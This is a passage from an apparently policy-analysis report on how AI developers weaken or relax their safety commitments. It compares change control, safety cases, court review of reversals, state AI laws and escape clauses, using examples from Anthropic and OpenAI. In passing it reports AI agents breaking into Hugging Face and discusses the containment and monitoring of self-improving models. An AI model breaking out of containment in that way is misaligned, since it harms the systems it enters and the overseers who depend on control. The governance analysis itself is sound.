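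Both corrections make the test more accurate, but the company can make only the more cautious one without prior approval. The other has to wait for a reviewer, though the delay could be short because the reviewer can check the leaked answers and score the same models both ways.

The regulator sees the deletion only because the duty to stop is in the baseline. If the duty were a separate voluntary promise, the company could use the Nuclear Energy Institute's five steps instead. At step 2, the company might argue that no model had ever triggered the duty, so dropping it would affect no working safeguard. If no regulator had relied on the promise and the company had not made it to prevent a past problem from recurring, the remaining steps would let the company delete it without telling anyone. So a drafter who wants a change-control regime to protect a promise must put the promise in the baseline.

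### No licence and no agreed safety analysis

AI developers have no operating licence that a regulator could refuse to amend, but contracts and charters can partly substitute for one. Changes that fail the screen could go for approval to the enforcer in the covenant described earlier, or to a testing institute named in the company's charter. Neither would have the NRC's legal powers to inspect a site and order it to shut down, so the company would have to agree in advance to grant access and to wait for a decision before making the change.

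A 12-month review would be too slow for policies that change every few months, but few changes should need one. Of Anthropic's four policy versions in early 2026, only version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment, would clearly have needed approval. Anthropic could have approved version 3.2 itself because that version strengthened external review. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 changed the wording of capability thresholds, so someone would have had to judge whether the new wording was less cautious. A specialist reviewer might decide such questions within 30 days. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the old text should stay in force. Otherwise, a company could win approval by overwhelming the reviewer with paperwork.

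The lack of an agreed safety analysis is a harder problem. A reactor stays much the same for decades, and engineers can use records of many similar pumps to estimate how often one fails. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a new AI model would contribute to a catastrophe, so nobody can say whether a change increases that risk more than minimally. The test for emergency plans transfers better to AI because it compares what the safeguards can do before and after a change, and developers can partly measure this.

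### Safety cases as a baseline

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writer divides a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

For an AI model, the main claim might be that releasing it will not significantly help anyone build a biological weapon. One supporting claim could be that classifiers block nearly all dangerous requests, with attack tests as evidence. Another could be that thieves cannot easily copy the model weights and run them without the classifiers. A third could be that the company will withdraw the model if either protection fails. Deleting the duty to withdraw would remove the support for the third claim, so it would need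 approval. Changing the format of a report would affect none of the claims, so the company could do it without waiting for approval.

A safety case would thus let a reviewer see which promises the argument depends on, without an agreed estimate of accident frequency. But it would need frequent rewriting. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI, including arguments that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. These arguments are the easiest to test but fail as models improve, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests. A developer would often have to replace its baseline just when a new model was ready and commercial pressure was greatest.

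A detailed safety case can also reassure people even when it is unsound. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, after leaking fuel probably ignited on a hot pipe. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years. They had treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

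Anthropic's Risk Reports already resemble safety cases. The company could use the latest report as a baseline and screen every policy change against it. An outside reviewer would have to approve each report first, because otherwise the company could leave out commitments it expects to break.

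## Legal duties to explain why a commitment was weakened

A legal duty to explain lets a company weaken a safety commitment but requires it to give its reasons. This is a lighter constraint than prior approval, which lets a regulator refuse the change. American federal agencies have worked under this kind of duty for decades, and judges can overturn their decisions when the explanation is poor. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have recently included a similar duty in their rules for AI developers, with much weaker checks on the explanation.

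### How judges review an agency that changes its mind

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal court must set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on reversals concerned car safety. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. It thought this could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in nearly all new cars, and people could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The department, under a new president, dropped the whole requirement.

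In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must justify repealing a rule by the same standard as adopting one. It must examine the evidence and explain how the evidence leads to its decision. The justices unanimously found that the Department of Transportation had failed to consider requiring airbags, the obvious answer if detachable belts were the problem. The department issued a new rule in 1984, and automatic protection began to reach new cars from the 1987 model year.

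In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court required less explanation for a policy change than the broadcasters wanted. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided that even one could be indecent. The Court upheld the change by five votes to four. It held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and has good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency owes a fuller explanation if it relies on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

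In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Court refused to defer to a 2011 Department of Labor rule because the department had given almost no explanation for reversing a policy that employers relied on. Since 1978 the department had treated service advisers at car dealerships as exempt from overtime pay, and dealers had designed their pay plans around this.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The department ended it in 2017 because the attorney general thought it unlawful. The Court, again by five to four, faulted the department for not considering whether to keep the protection from deportation while ending benefits such as work permits, and for ignoring people who had relied on the programme when they enrolled in degrees,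 started businesses or bought homes. The government argued that the programme had expressly conferred no rights. The Court replied that this disclaimer might weaken the case for protecting people's reliance, but the department still had to consider that reliance. The Court also disregarded better reasons that a later secretary supplied nine months after the decision.

The Court limited the doctrine's reach in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration had rejected their products for lacking evidence that its earlier guidance had not required. An appeals court called this a "surprise switcheroo". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the appeals court had been too quick to read ambiguous, heavily caveated guidance as a firm position, according to National Law Review. It sent the case back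 for a decision on whether a separate agency error had affected the result, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion* (2025). Justice Alito wrote that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion "is not a 'serious reliance interest,'" as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025).

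If the same reasoning applied to AI developers, a company that filled its safety framework with caveats could weaken the framework more easily later, because nobody could show that the company had taken a firm position.

Together, the cases give a judge five questions to ask about a reversal.

1. Does the agency admit that it is changing its position?
2. Does it give good reasons, and do they lead to this decision?
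3. If the old rule rested on different facts, does the agency explain what has changed?
4. Has it considered the people who relied on the old rule?
5. Has it considered a smaller change that would solve the problem?

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days" (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The statute sets no standard for the justification, so a single weak paragraph might be enough.

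The law does not define "material modification" either (DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer is the first to judge whether it owes an explanation. If this law had covered Anthropic's 2025 footnote on insiders, the company would have had to decide whether the footnote was a material modification. The 30 days also appear to run from the date of the change, so a developer could weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish its reasons on 31 March.

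California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that lied about test results to justify weakening a commitment would probably violate this rule, but one that gave an honest, unconvincing reason would not. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

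New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same 30-day duty. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations, and private citizens gain no right to sue. Unlike California's law, the act also creates an office that can write rules, within the Department of Financial Services. The office may add reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency, which could plausibly include a list of points that every justification must cover.

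Illinois copied the duty to justify and added outside audits. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law, along with the reasons for it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no equivalent. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required such audits, starting in 2030 so that AI auditing firms had time to develop. The enacted law does not require them.

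The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework. If the developer weakened the framework and posted a justification on time, the auditor can report full compliance even if the justification is poor.

In Europe, the AI Act's Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers sign it to show that they comply with the Act. In the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask signatories to include a changelog with every update, explaining how and why they changed the framework, and to send the new version to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days. Signatories also promise that the framework will be "state-of-the-art" and will keep serious risks acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act. The AI Office can therefore object to the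 new framework itself, even if the developer's reasons for the change seem sound. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) had announced, and fines under the Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Rule | Must the decision-maker give reasons? | Can anyone reject the reasons as inadequate? |
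| --- | --- | --- |
| American federal agencies | Yes, when they decide | Yes, a court can cancel the decision |
| California | Yes, within 30 days | No, though the attorney general can pursue false statements |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes, within 30 days | No, unless the new office writes rules on content |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, within 30 days | No, the auditor checks compliance with the law |
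| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in a changelog | Not directly, but the AI Office can challenge the new framework |

None of the three state laws stops a developer from weakening its framework, and the penalties are small. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares California's maximum penalty of $1 million with Anthropic's revenue, which was then approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies.

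### Anthropic's explanation under the court test

No court reviews a private company's policy in this way, and Anthropic addresses the state laws mainly in a separate compliance document. But on 24 February 2026 Anthropic published an explanation of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the version that removed the general promise to pause. The explanation is longer and more candid than any of the state laws would require, so it is a fair test case.

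Anthropic only partly admits the change in the post. It says that it is restructuring the policy and that the goals in its new roadmap are not binding. But it never uses the word "pause", so someone who read only the post would not learn that Anthropic had dropped its best-known promise. A judge would also read the policy published that day, which does discuss pausing, and would probably conclude that the company knew what it was changing.

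Anthropic's reasons in the post are blurry thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that may be too hard for one company. These are good reasons to doubt that thresholds will persuade governments or that the safeguards will be ready. They do not by themselves explain why Anthropic should carry on without the safeguards, since the old policy called for stopping in that case. The argument about less careful rivals links these reasons to the decision, but Anthropic makes it in the policy and hardly at all in the post.

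Anthropic's explanation is strongest on the facts behind the old rule. The company lists four things it had hoped the 2023 policy would achieve and says which happened. Its own safeguards improved and other developers adopted similar frameworks, but governments did not act as it had hoped. It also concedes that it had expected some later safeguards to be impossible for one company alone, and had counted on governments to help by then. Few agencies assess their own earlier reasoning so openly, though much of this assessment rests on Anthropic's word. The company supports its point about governments with a general description of American politics.

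The post does not mention anyone who relied on the promise, such as employees who joined because of it or legislators who may have thought a law less urgent. Karnofsky discussed their complaints on a forum, but he was not giving the company's official reasons. Anthropic's best defence would be its statement that the policy is a "living document" it had always planned to revise, and the e-cigarette ruling would support this. But under *Regents*, a decision-maker must consider who relied on its old position even if it gave a disclaimer.

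Anthropic considers one alternative, defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. It sensibly rejects this for undermining the spirit of the policy, but the alternative was hardly a serious one. Anthropic does not discuss keeping the pause for the dangers it had already defined, limiting the pause to a few months, or letting the trustees decide when competitors had made it pointless. The Department of Transportation made the same kind of mistake when it found a fault in one type of seatbelt and dropped its airbag requirement too.

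A court would probably send this explanation back because of the last two points. Anthropic could fix the explanation within a week, partly by drawing on Karnofsky's essay, without restoring its promise to pause.

### Does having to explain hold anyone back?

Agencies do lose cases when they explain themselves badly. Federal agencies have usually won about 70 percent of challenges to their rules. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University counted nearly 250 challenges to agency actions of the first Trump administration, many of them attempts to loosen rules, and found that the agencies won only about 22 percent. The institute had argued against several of these actions in court, and it counted an action as a loss if the agency withdrew it after someone sued. Many of the losses had little to do with poor reasons, because the agency had misread a statute or skipped a required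 step. Court review stopped a lot of hasty deregulation, but the 22 percent figure overstates the effect of the duty to explain.

A defeat in court often only delays the change. William Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) examined rules that the federal appeals court in Washington sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995, and found that the agencies still achieved their goals in about 80 percent of cases. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott had earlier found that challengers won major changes after about 40 percent of such decisions. Although the two studies measured different things, both suggest that a determined agency can usually get most of what it wants by writing a better explanation.

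Delaying a change can still decide whether it happens. The Department of Homeland Security announced the end of its programme in September 2017, but the Supreme Court did not rule until June 2020. In the meantime, lower courts ordered the department to keep renewing people's protection. Seven months after the ruling, a new president took office and kept the programme. The court orders, as well as the duty to explain, had held back the change, but the state AI laws do not provide for an order that keeps an old safety framework in force.

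Researchers disagree about how much court review slows agencies down. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that defeats in court helped push the car-safety regulator away from writing rules and towards recalling defective cars. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee studied decades of rules from the Department of the Interior and found little sign that procedure and court review had seriously slowed the department. An AI developer may be more sensitive to delay than either agency, since it might rewrite its policy several times a year.

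British company law suggests that companies often explain themselves poorly when no judge reads the explanations. Since the 1990s, companies listed in London have had to follow a code of good governance or explain why they depart from it. The code recommends, for example, that different people serve as chair and chief executive. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud examined 245 large companies from 1998 to 2004. More companies complied each year, but in about 17 percent of cases of non-compliance the company gave no explanation, and in many others it used a standard sentence that would have fitted any company. A 2009 study for the European Commission found that over 60 percent of explanations across the member states were insufficient.

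Shareholders were supposed to punish empty explanations by selling their shares or voting against directors. But Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li found in 2006 that investors tended to tolerate departures from the code as long as the company performed well. Investors in a fast-growing AI developer are likely to be just as forgiving. The explanations were still informative. Arcot and Bruno found that companies with specific, credible reasons for departing from the code outperformed those that simply complied. A strict rule would have left the companies with good reasons worse off, which is the best argument for letting a developer change its framework if it can explain why.

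### Pretext, and who reads the record

Even a detailed explanation may leave out the real reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the official reason, protecting minority voters, was contrived. Documents showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question before he looked for another department to request it. The challengers had those documents only because an agency must give a court the record behind its decision, and the public gets no similar record from an AI developer.

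Gallagher thinks the most revealing account of Anthropic's change came from Karnofsky, who described the pressure to find models safe. She compares this with an executive's remark about competitors. The comparison shows how a company with several true reasons can choose which to emphasise, and a ban on false statements would not cover that. It is far from proving pretext, because Anthropic mentioned rivals in the policy itself.

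A written justification still helps people who can act on it. California protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, so a safety engineer who knows that a published reason misstates her test results can report that specific statement. Investors in a listed company can sue over misleading statements that affected the share price, though only for their own losses. A later court or attorney general can also hold the company to the reasons it gave. If a developer drops a safeguard because rivals are close and doesn't restore it after they fall behind, everyone can see that the stated reason no longer applies.

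Gallagher objects that outside checks achieve little if companies write the standards themselves, because a developer can write a framework that is easy to follow and then pass the audit. She proposes that an independent body write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for company accounts. She cites a counterargument from Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A rule requiring developers to explain why they weakened a commitment could avoid much of this dispute, because it would not tell them which safeguards to use.

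New York's office could try such a rule first by requiring a developer to quote the old and new wording side by side, answer the five questions, and publish its answers 30 days before a weakening takes effect, except in emergencies. The office may not have the power to impose the waiting period, since the statute gives a developer 30 days to publish. Illinois could go further by amending its law so that auditors compare the published reasons with the papers the board saw. A developer could still weaken its framework under both rules, but it would have to give the public the same reasons it gave its directors.

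## Conditions for relaxing a commitment, published in advance

A company that explains itself only after weakening a promise can choose the reasons that suit it. It has less choice if it has already published which reasons would be good enough. A term that states in advance when someone may relax a commitment is an escape clause. People may find a promise with a clear escape clause easier to believe than an absolute one, even though the clause sounds like a weakness, because they can imagine the company keeping such a promise.

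### Why a costly exit can help

Economists developed this argument for central banks. Once a government has promised low inflation, it has a reason to let prices rise faster, because doing so briefly creates jobs. A strict rule prevents this but also stops the central bank from responding to a war or an oil crisis. In *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1989), Robert Flood and Peter Isard argued that a bank may do best by following a simple rule in ordinary times and departing from it after a large shock, provided each departure carries a penalty for the policymaker.

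Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can overrule her, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. After a small shock, overruling her isn't worth the penalty. After a large shock it would be, so she gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The government's power therefore changes what she does after large shocks, even though the government never uses it.

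Under this rule, an AI developer would keep a safeguard unless keeping it cost more than using the exit. Suppose a developer promises in year one to keep a safeguard, and in year three faces one of the situations below. The numbers are invented.

| Situation in year three | Chance | Loss from keeping the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary competition | 70% | 5 |
| Rivals close | 20% | 20 |
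| The safeguard creates a security hole | 10% | 100 |

The promise is worth 30 to the company if everyone is sure the company will keep the safeguard. If people think there is a 10 percent chance that it won't, the promise is worth 10 percent less.

| Cost of using the exit | When the company relaxes | Value of the promise | Average loss from keeping the safeguard | Average cost of exits | Net gain |
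| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Always | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Rivals close, or security hole | 21 | 3.5 | 3 | 14.5 |
| 25 | Security hole only | 27 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 17 |
| No exit | Never | 30 | 17.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

If the company can exit without penalty, its promise is worthless. With a penalty of 10, it still exits whenever rivals are close. With a penalty of 25, it exits only when the safeguard has gone badly wrong, and it does better than it would with an absolute promise. A penalty of 70 would leave it with a payoff of 12.5, no better than if it had no exit.

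The bottom row also assumes people believe the company would accept a loss of 100 to keep its word. They probably wouldn't believe this, and then they would have to guess how large a loss it would accept. A published exit gives them a much better idea of that limit.

### Six parts of a usable condition

Suppose a developer's classifiers block requests for help with biological weapons, and the developer wants to be able to relax them if the same help becomes available everywhere. A complete escape clause would have six parts.

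1. An observable measure: a model that anyone can download does at least as well as the developer's own model, with its classifiers off, on a secret test of weapons knowledge.
2. A named outside judge: a testing institute with no stake in the company runs the test.
3. A burden of proof: the company has to make the case, and the classifiers stay on if the result is unclear.
4. A time limit: permission lasts 90 days.
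5. Automatic return: the classifiers go back on at day 91 unless the institute approves another 90 days.
6. A public record: the company publishes its application, the result and the dates before it relaxes anything.

Unless the original commitment returns automatically, a time limit on relaxing it may lead only to a meeting at which the company decides to carry on. The limit's effect depends on what happens if nobody acts. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that when Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Under that arrangement, the precaution ends if nobody extends it.

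Automatically restoring a relaxed commitment works for classifiers, which a company can switch back on within hours, but it does nothing about model weights stolen while the commitment was relaxed.

### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax safeguards because rivals already create a similar risk. OpenAI added one to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause's summary, "we may adjust our requirements", but the full clause is stricter.

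OpenAI's clause applies when another developer builds or releases a dangerously capable system without "comparable safeguards". OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" this, which puts the burden of proof on the company, but the clause does not define "comparable" or name anyone to check the confirmation. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards for that danger if it judges that doing so does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

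The last condition compares OpenAI with the careless rival. If that rival blocks 20 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the condition by blocking 25 percent. What limits OpenAI is therefore the condition about overall risk, which it assesses itself. The permission has no end date, and OpenAI does not promise to restore the safeguard if the rival improves.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments". A rival's carelessness could therefore lead the group to lower its standard, and OpenAI would have no duty to acknowledge the change at that stage.

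OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, its highest capability level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed a model as Critical for hacking, apparently with the 2025 text still in force. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as unfinished.

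OpenAI has added safeguards since the summer. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. Under this process, the internal group "may" review decisions and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. The committee is the closest thing to an outside judge, although most of the Foundation's board also sits on the company's board.

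### Anthropic's Appendix A

Anthropic's early escape clauses specified when the company could stop following a rule. Williams and Freund quote the 2023 version, which covered only an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely. The 2024 version applied whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic promised that it would then press the American government to act.

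Since version 3.0, the policy has placed no general duty on Anthropic to pause. Appendix A instead lists three situations in which a duty begins. These were unchanged in version 3.4, issued on 8 July 2026, though by then the appendix also said that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
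- If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it must match their protection and delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply, it must make "a significant effort" to match it, but need not delay.

Anthropic must slow down only when it has clear evidence, but a change of belief is enough for it to speed up again. If even one competitor is careless, Anthropic has no duty to match the others. So when rivals are close and one is careless, neither duty to delay applies, although the original policy would have mattered most in that situation.

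The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. In February it meant that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress in AI into one. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July, when it clarified that a steady overall pace would not count. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools but holds steady with them, the tools have doubled the pace, but the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend gives little sign of runaway acceleration. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

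Nobody outside the company has to confirm that one of these situations applies. The trustees are involved only through their right to approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk. If Anthropic judges in a report that the industry-wide risk is high but justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, it must also publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The last requirement makes relaxing the commitment a little less attractive. But if management thinks marginal risk played only a minor role, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide alone.

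| Part | OpenAI's marginal-risk clause | Anthropic's Appendix A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observable measure | Partly, since a rival's release is visible but "comparable" is undefined | Weak, since it depends on a "significant lead" and a shifting threshold |
| Outside judge | No | No, though trustees approve some related reports |
| Burden of proof | On the company | Reversed, since the duty needs strong or clear evidence to begin |
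| Time limit | No | No |
| Automatic return | No | Yes in principle, because a duty applies again if its situation recurs |
| Public record | Yes | Partly, through Risk Reports |

### Exits inside the thresholds

Some developers take other developers' models into account when they define which models are dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, quotes Meta as setting its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enables that scenario, Meta's model may fall below the threshold, in which case Meta's promise to stop development would not apply. Meta could then continue without relaxing a safeguard, so a time limit on relaxing safeguards or a duty to restore them would not apply either.

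Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons counts harm beyond a baseline without generative AI. OpenAI compares help for novice weapon-makers with the tools available in 2021. Rivals' releases can't move either baseline, though OpenAI can consider those releases when it chooses safeguards. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so it has little need for an escape clause.

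### Tariffs, budgets and interest rates

Trade treaties let a government restrict imports temporarily if a surge seriously harms one of its industries. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that this escape clause helps governments sign treaties and stay in them, because nobody can foresee how much pressure an industry will apply. They also found that using the clause has to carry a penalty, or governments would use it constantly.

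In March 2002 the United States used this exit to impose tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and the European Union threatened to retaliate with tariffs on more than $2 billion of American goods. The ruling and the threat led President Bush to end the steel tariffs in December, more than a year early. But they had lasted about 20 months, and foreign steelmakers received no compensation.

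An exit can also be too burdensome to use. Under the trade rules in force before 1995, a government that restricted imports was expected to offer compensation, and many governments avoided this by pressing exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily". Japan agreed to such a limit on cars sold to the United States in 1981. The 1995 trade rules banned these deals and made the official exit easier to use.

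People who want to spend money can misuse an exemption for emergencies if they also decide what counts as one. In the 1990s, American law capped much of the federal budget but exempted spending that the president and Congress designated as an emergency. For the 2000 budget, they designated about $4.5 billion for the census this way, although the Constitution has required a census every ten years since 1790.

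The European Union activated a general exemption from its deficit rules in March 2020 because of the pandemic. It set no end date, and after Russia invaded Ukraine it kept the exemption until the end of 2023. The original reason was sound, and the new one may have been too, but an exemption adopted for one emergency can easily stay in place for the next.

Germany's Constitutional Court can enforce the country's limit on government borrowing. Parliament suspended the limit during the pandemic, and the government later moved €60 billion of unused borrowing authority into a climate fund. In November 2023 the court cancelled the transfer, partly because the government had not shown how the money related to the emergency. In 2025 parliament exempted much defence spending from the limit by changing the constitution, which required a two-thirds vote and a public debate.

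The Federal Reserve tried a numerical condition in December 2012 under Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees. It promised to keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent and expected inflation below 2.5 percent. The Fed expected unemployment to reach that level around mid-2015, but the rate fell to 6.7 percent by the end of 2013, partly because people had stopped looking for work. The Fed first said it would probably keep rates low well past the threshold, then dropped the number in March 2014. It did not raise rates until December 2015.

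This was less of a failure than it sounds, because the Fed had said that crossing the threshold would allow a rate rise but not require one, and the promise to wait had already had much of its intended effect. But even unemployment, one of the best-measured numbers in economics, stopped being a good guide within about 15 months.

The gold standard, under which governments promised to exchange their money for a fixed amount of gold, has the best record. *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1995) describes it as a rule with an escape clause for wars and financial crises. Britain suspended payments in gold in 1797, during its war with France, and restored them at the old rate in 1821. People could lend to a government at war because they expected it to return to the rule. A war is hard to fake, but an AI developer can often influence the test that determines whether it may relax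 its commitment.

### Tests that age

A fixed test of an AI model can stop being a useful measure sooner than the unemployment rate did. Once a company knows which attacks its classifiers must block, it can train the classifiers on those attacks and score 99 percent while new attacks get through. In 2024, Anthropic stopped having its board approve tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. An outside judge can keep the questions secret and replace them, but then the company knows less about what it has to achieve.

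In late November 2026, OpenAI suggested limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, which could rise as confidence in safety grows, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admitted perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures.

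A waiting period is easier to measure, because anyone with access to a developer's records can count the days. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve later ones, and that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. But counting the days doesn't establish whether the developer used them to make the model safe.

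### When everyone points at someone else

If companies can relax their commitments based on what rivals do, they can all follow their policies and still leave the public at risk. Suppose four developers sell models that give equal help to weapon-makers, and this creates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that adding safeguards on its own would achieve nothing, since an attacker would use one of the other three models. The marginal risk from each is therefore zero, but the four could remove the whole 10 percent by acting together.

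Safeguards can also weaken because companies know little about their rivals' safeguards. Suppose two developers each have a clause that lets them lower their rate of blocking attacks to one percentage point above the other's, and each underestimates the other's rate by five points. Company A blocks 99 percent of attacks and company B blocks 90. A thinks B blocks 85, so it drops to 86. B then thinks A blocks 81 and drops to 82, after which A drops to 78. Each believes it is the more careful of the two. OpenAI's promise to share evidence for its comparison might expose such an error, if the rival is willing to reveal enough to correct it.

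A company that decides whether its own trigger has been met also has a reason to decide in its own favour. Williams and Freund think that if Anthropic had kept its pause promise and relied on the old exit, it would have been tempted to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. An outside judge could have dealt with that temptation, but in 2026 few organisations had the expertise and none had access to every rival's models.

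### The defenders' reply

Defenders of marginal-risk clauses point out that safeguards also harm legitimate users, since a classifier that blocks weapon-makers will also block some vaccine researchers. If a free model already gives the same help, the classifier protects nobody, and a company that could never relax it would be harming its users for the sake of consistency.

They also argue that rivalry can raise standards. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic's duty to match better safeguards also uses rivalry to raise standards. Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and the duty is the weakest of the three in Appendix A, but a clause can tighten standards as well as loosen them.

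Events in autumn 2026 give the defenders some support. Anthropic delayed training despite close rivals, and OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models, though it did so just after several security incidents. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

The argument about free alternatives is convincing when an attacker can switch to another model, but it fails when the danger comes from the developer's own systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, weaker containment at another laboratory would not have reduced the damage. Yet OpenAI's marginal-risk clause covers every danger its framework tracks, including AI that improves itself. A narrower clause would apply only to help that people could get elsewhere. It would keep the rules on containing and monitoring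 OpenAI's own models in force whatever its rivals do.

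## Commitments that bind several developers at once

Reciprocal commitments reduce what a developer loses by keeping a promise, whereas most devices add to what it loses by breaking one. A developer that holds back alone loses customers to rivals that don't. In the earlier pledge example, a company with close rivals would have lost 25 by pausing, so it broke its pledge and lost only 10. If its rivals pause too, they can't take its customers, and its loss from pausing should fall towards 5, the loss for a company whose rivals are far behind. The company would then do better to keep its pledge.

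### How patient do rivals have to be?

Suppose two developers decide each quarter whether to hold back until their safeguards are ready or to race ahead. The table shows what one of them earns, in invented units.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
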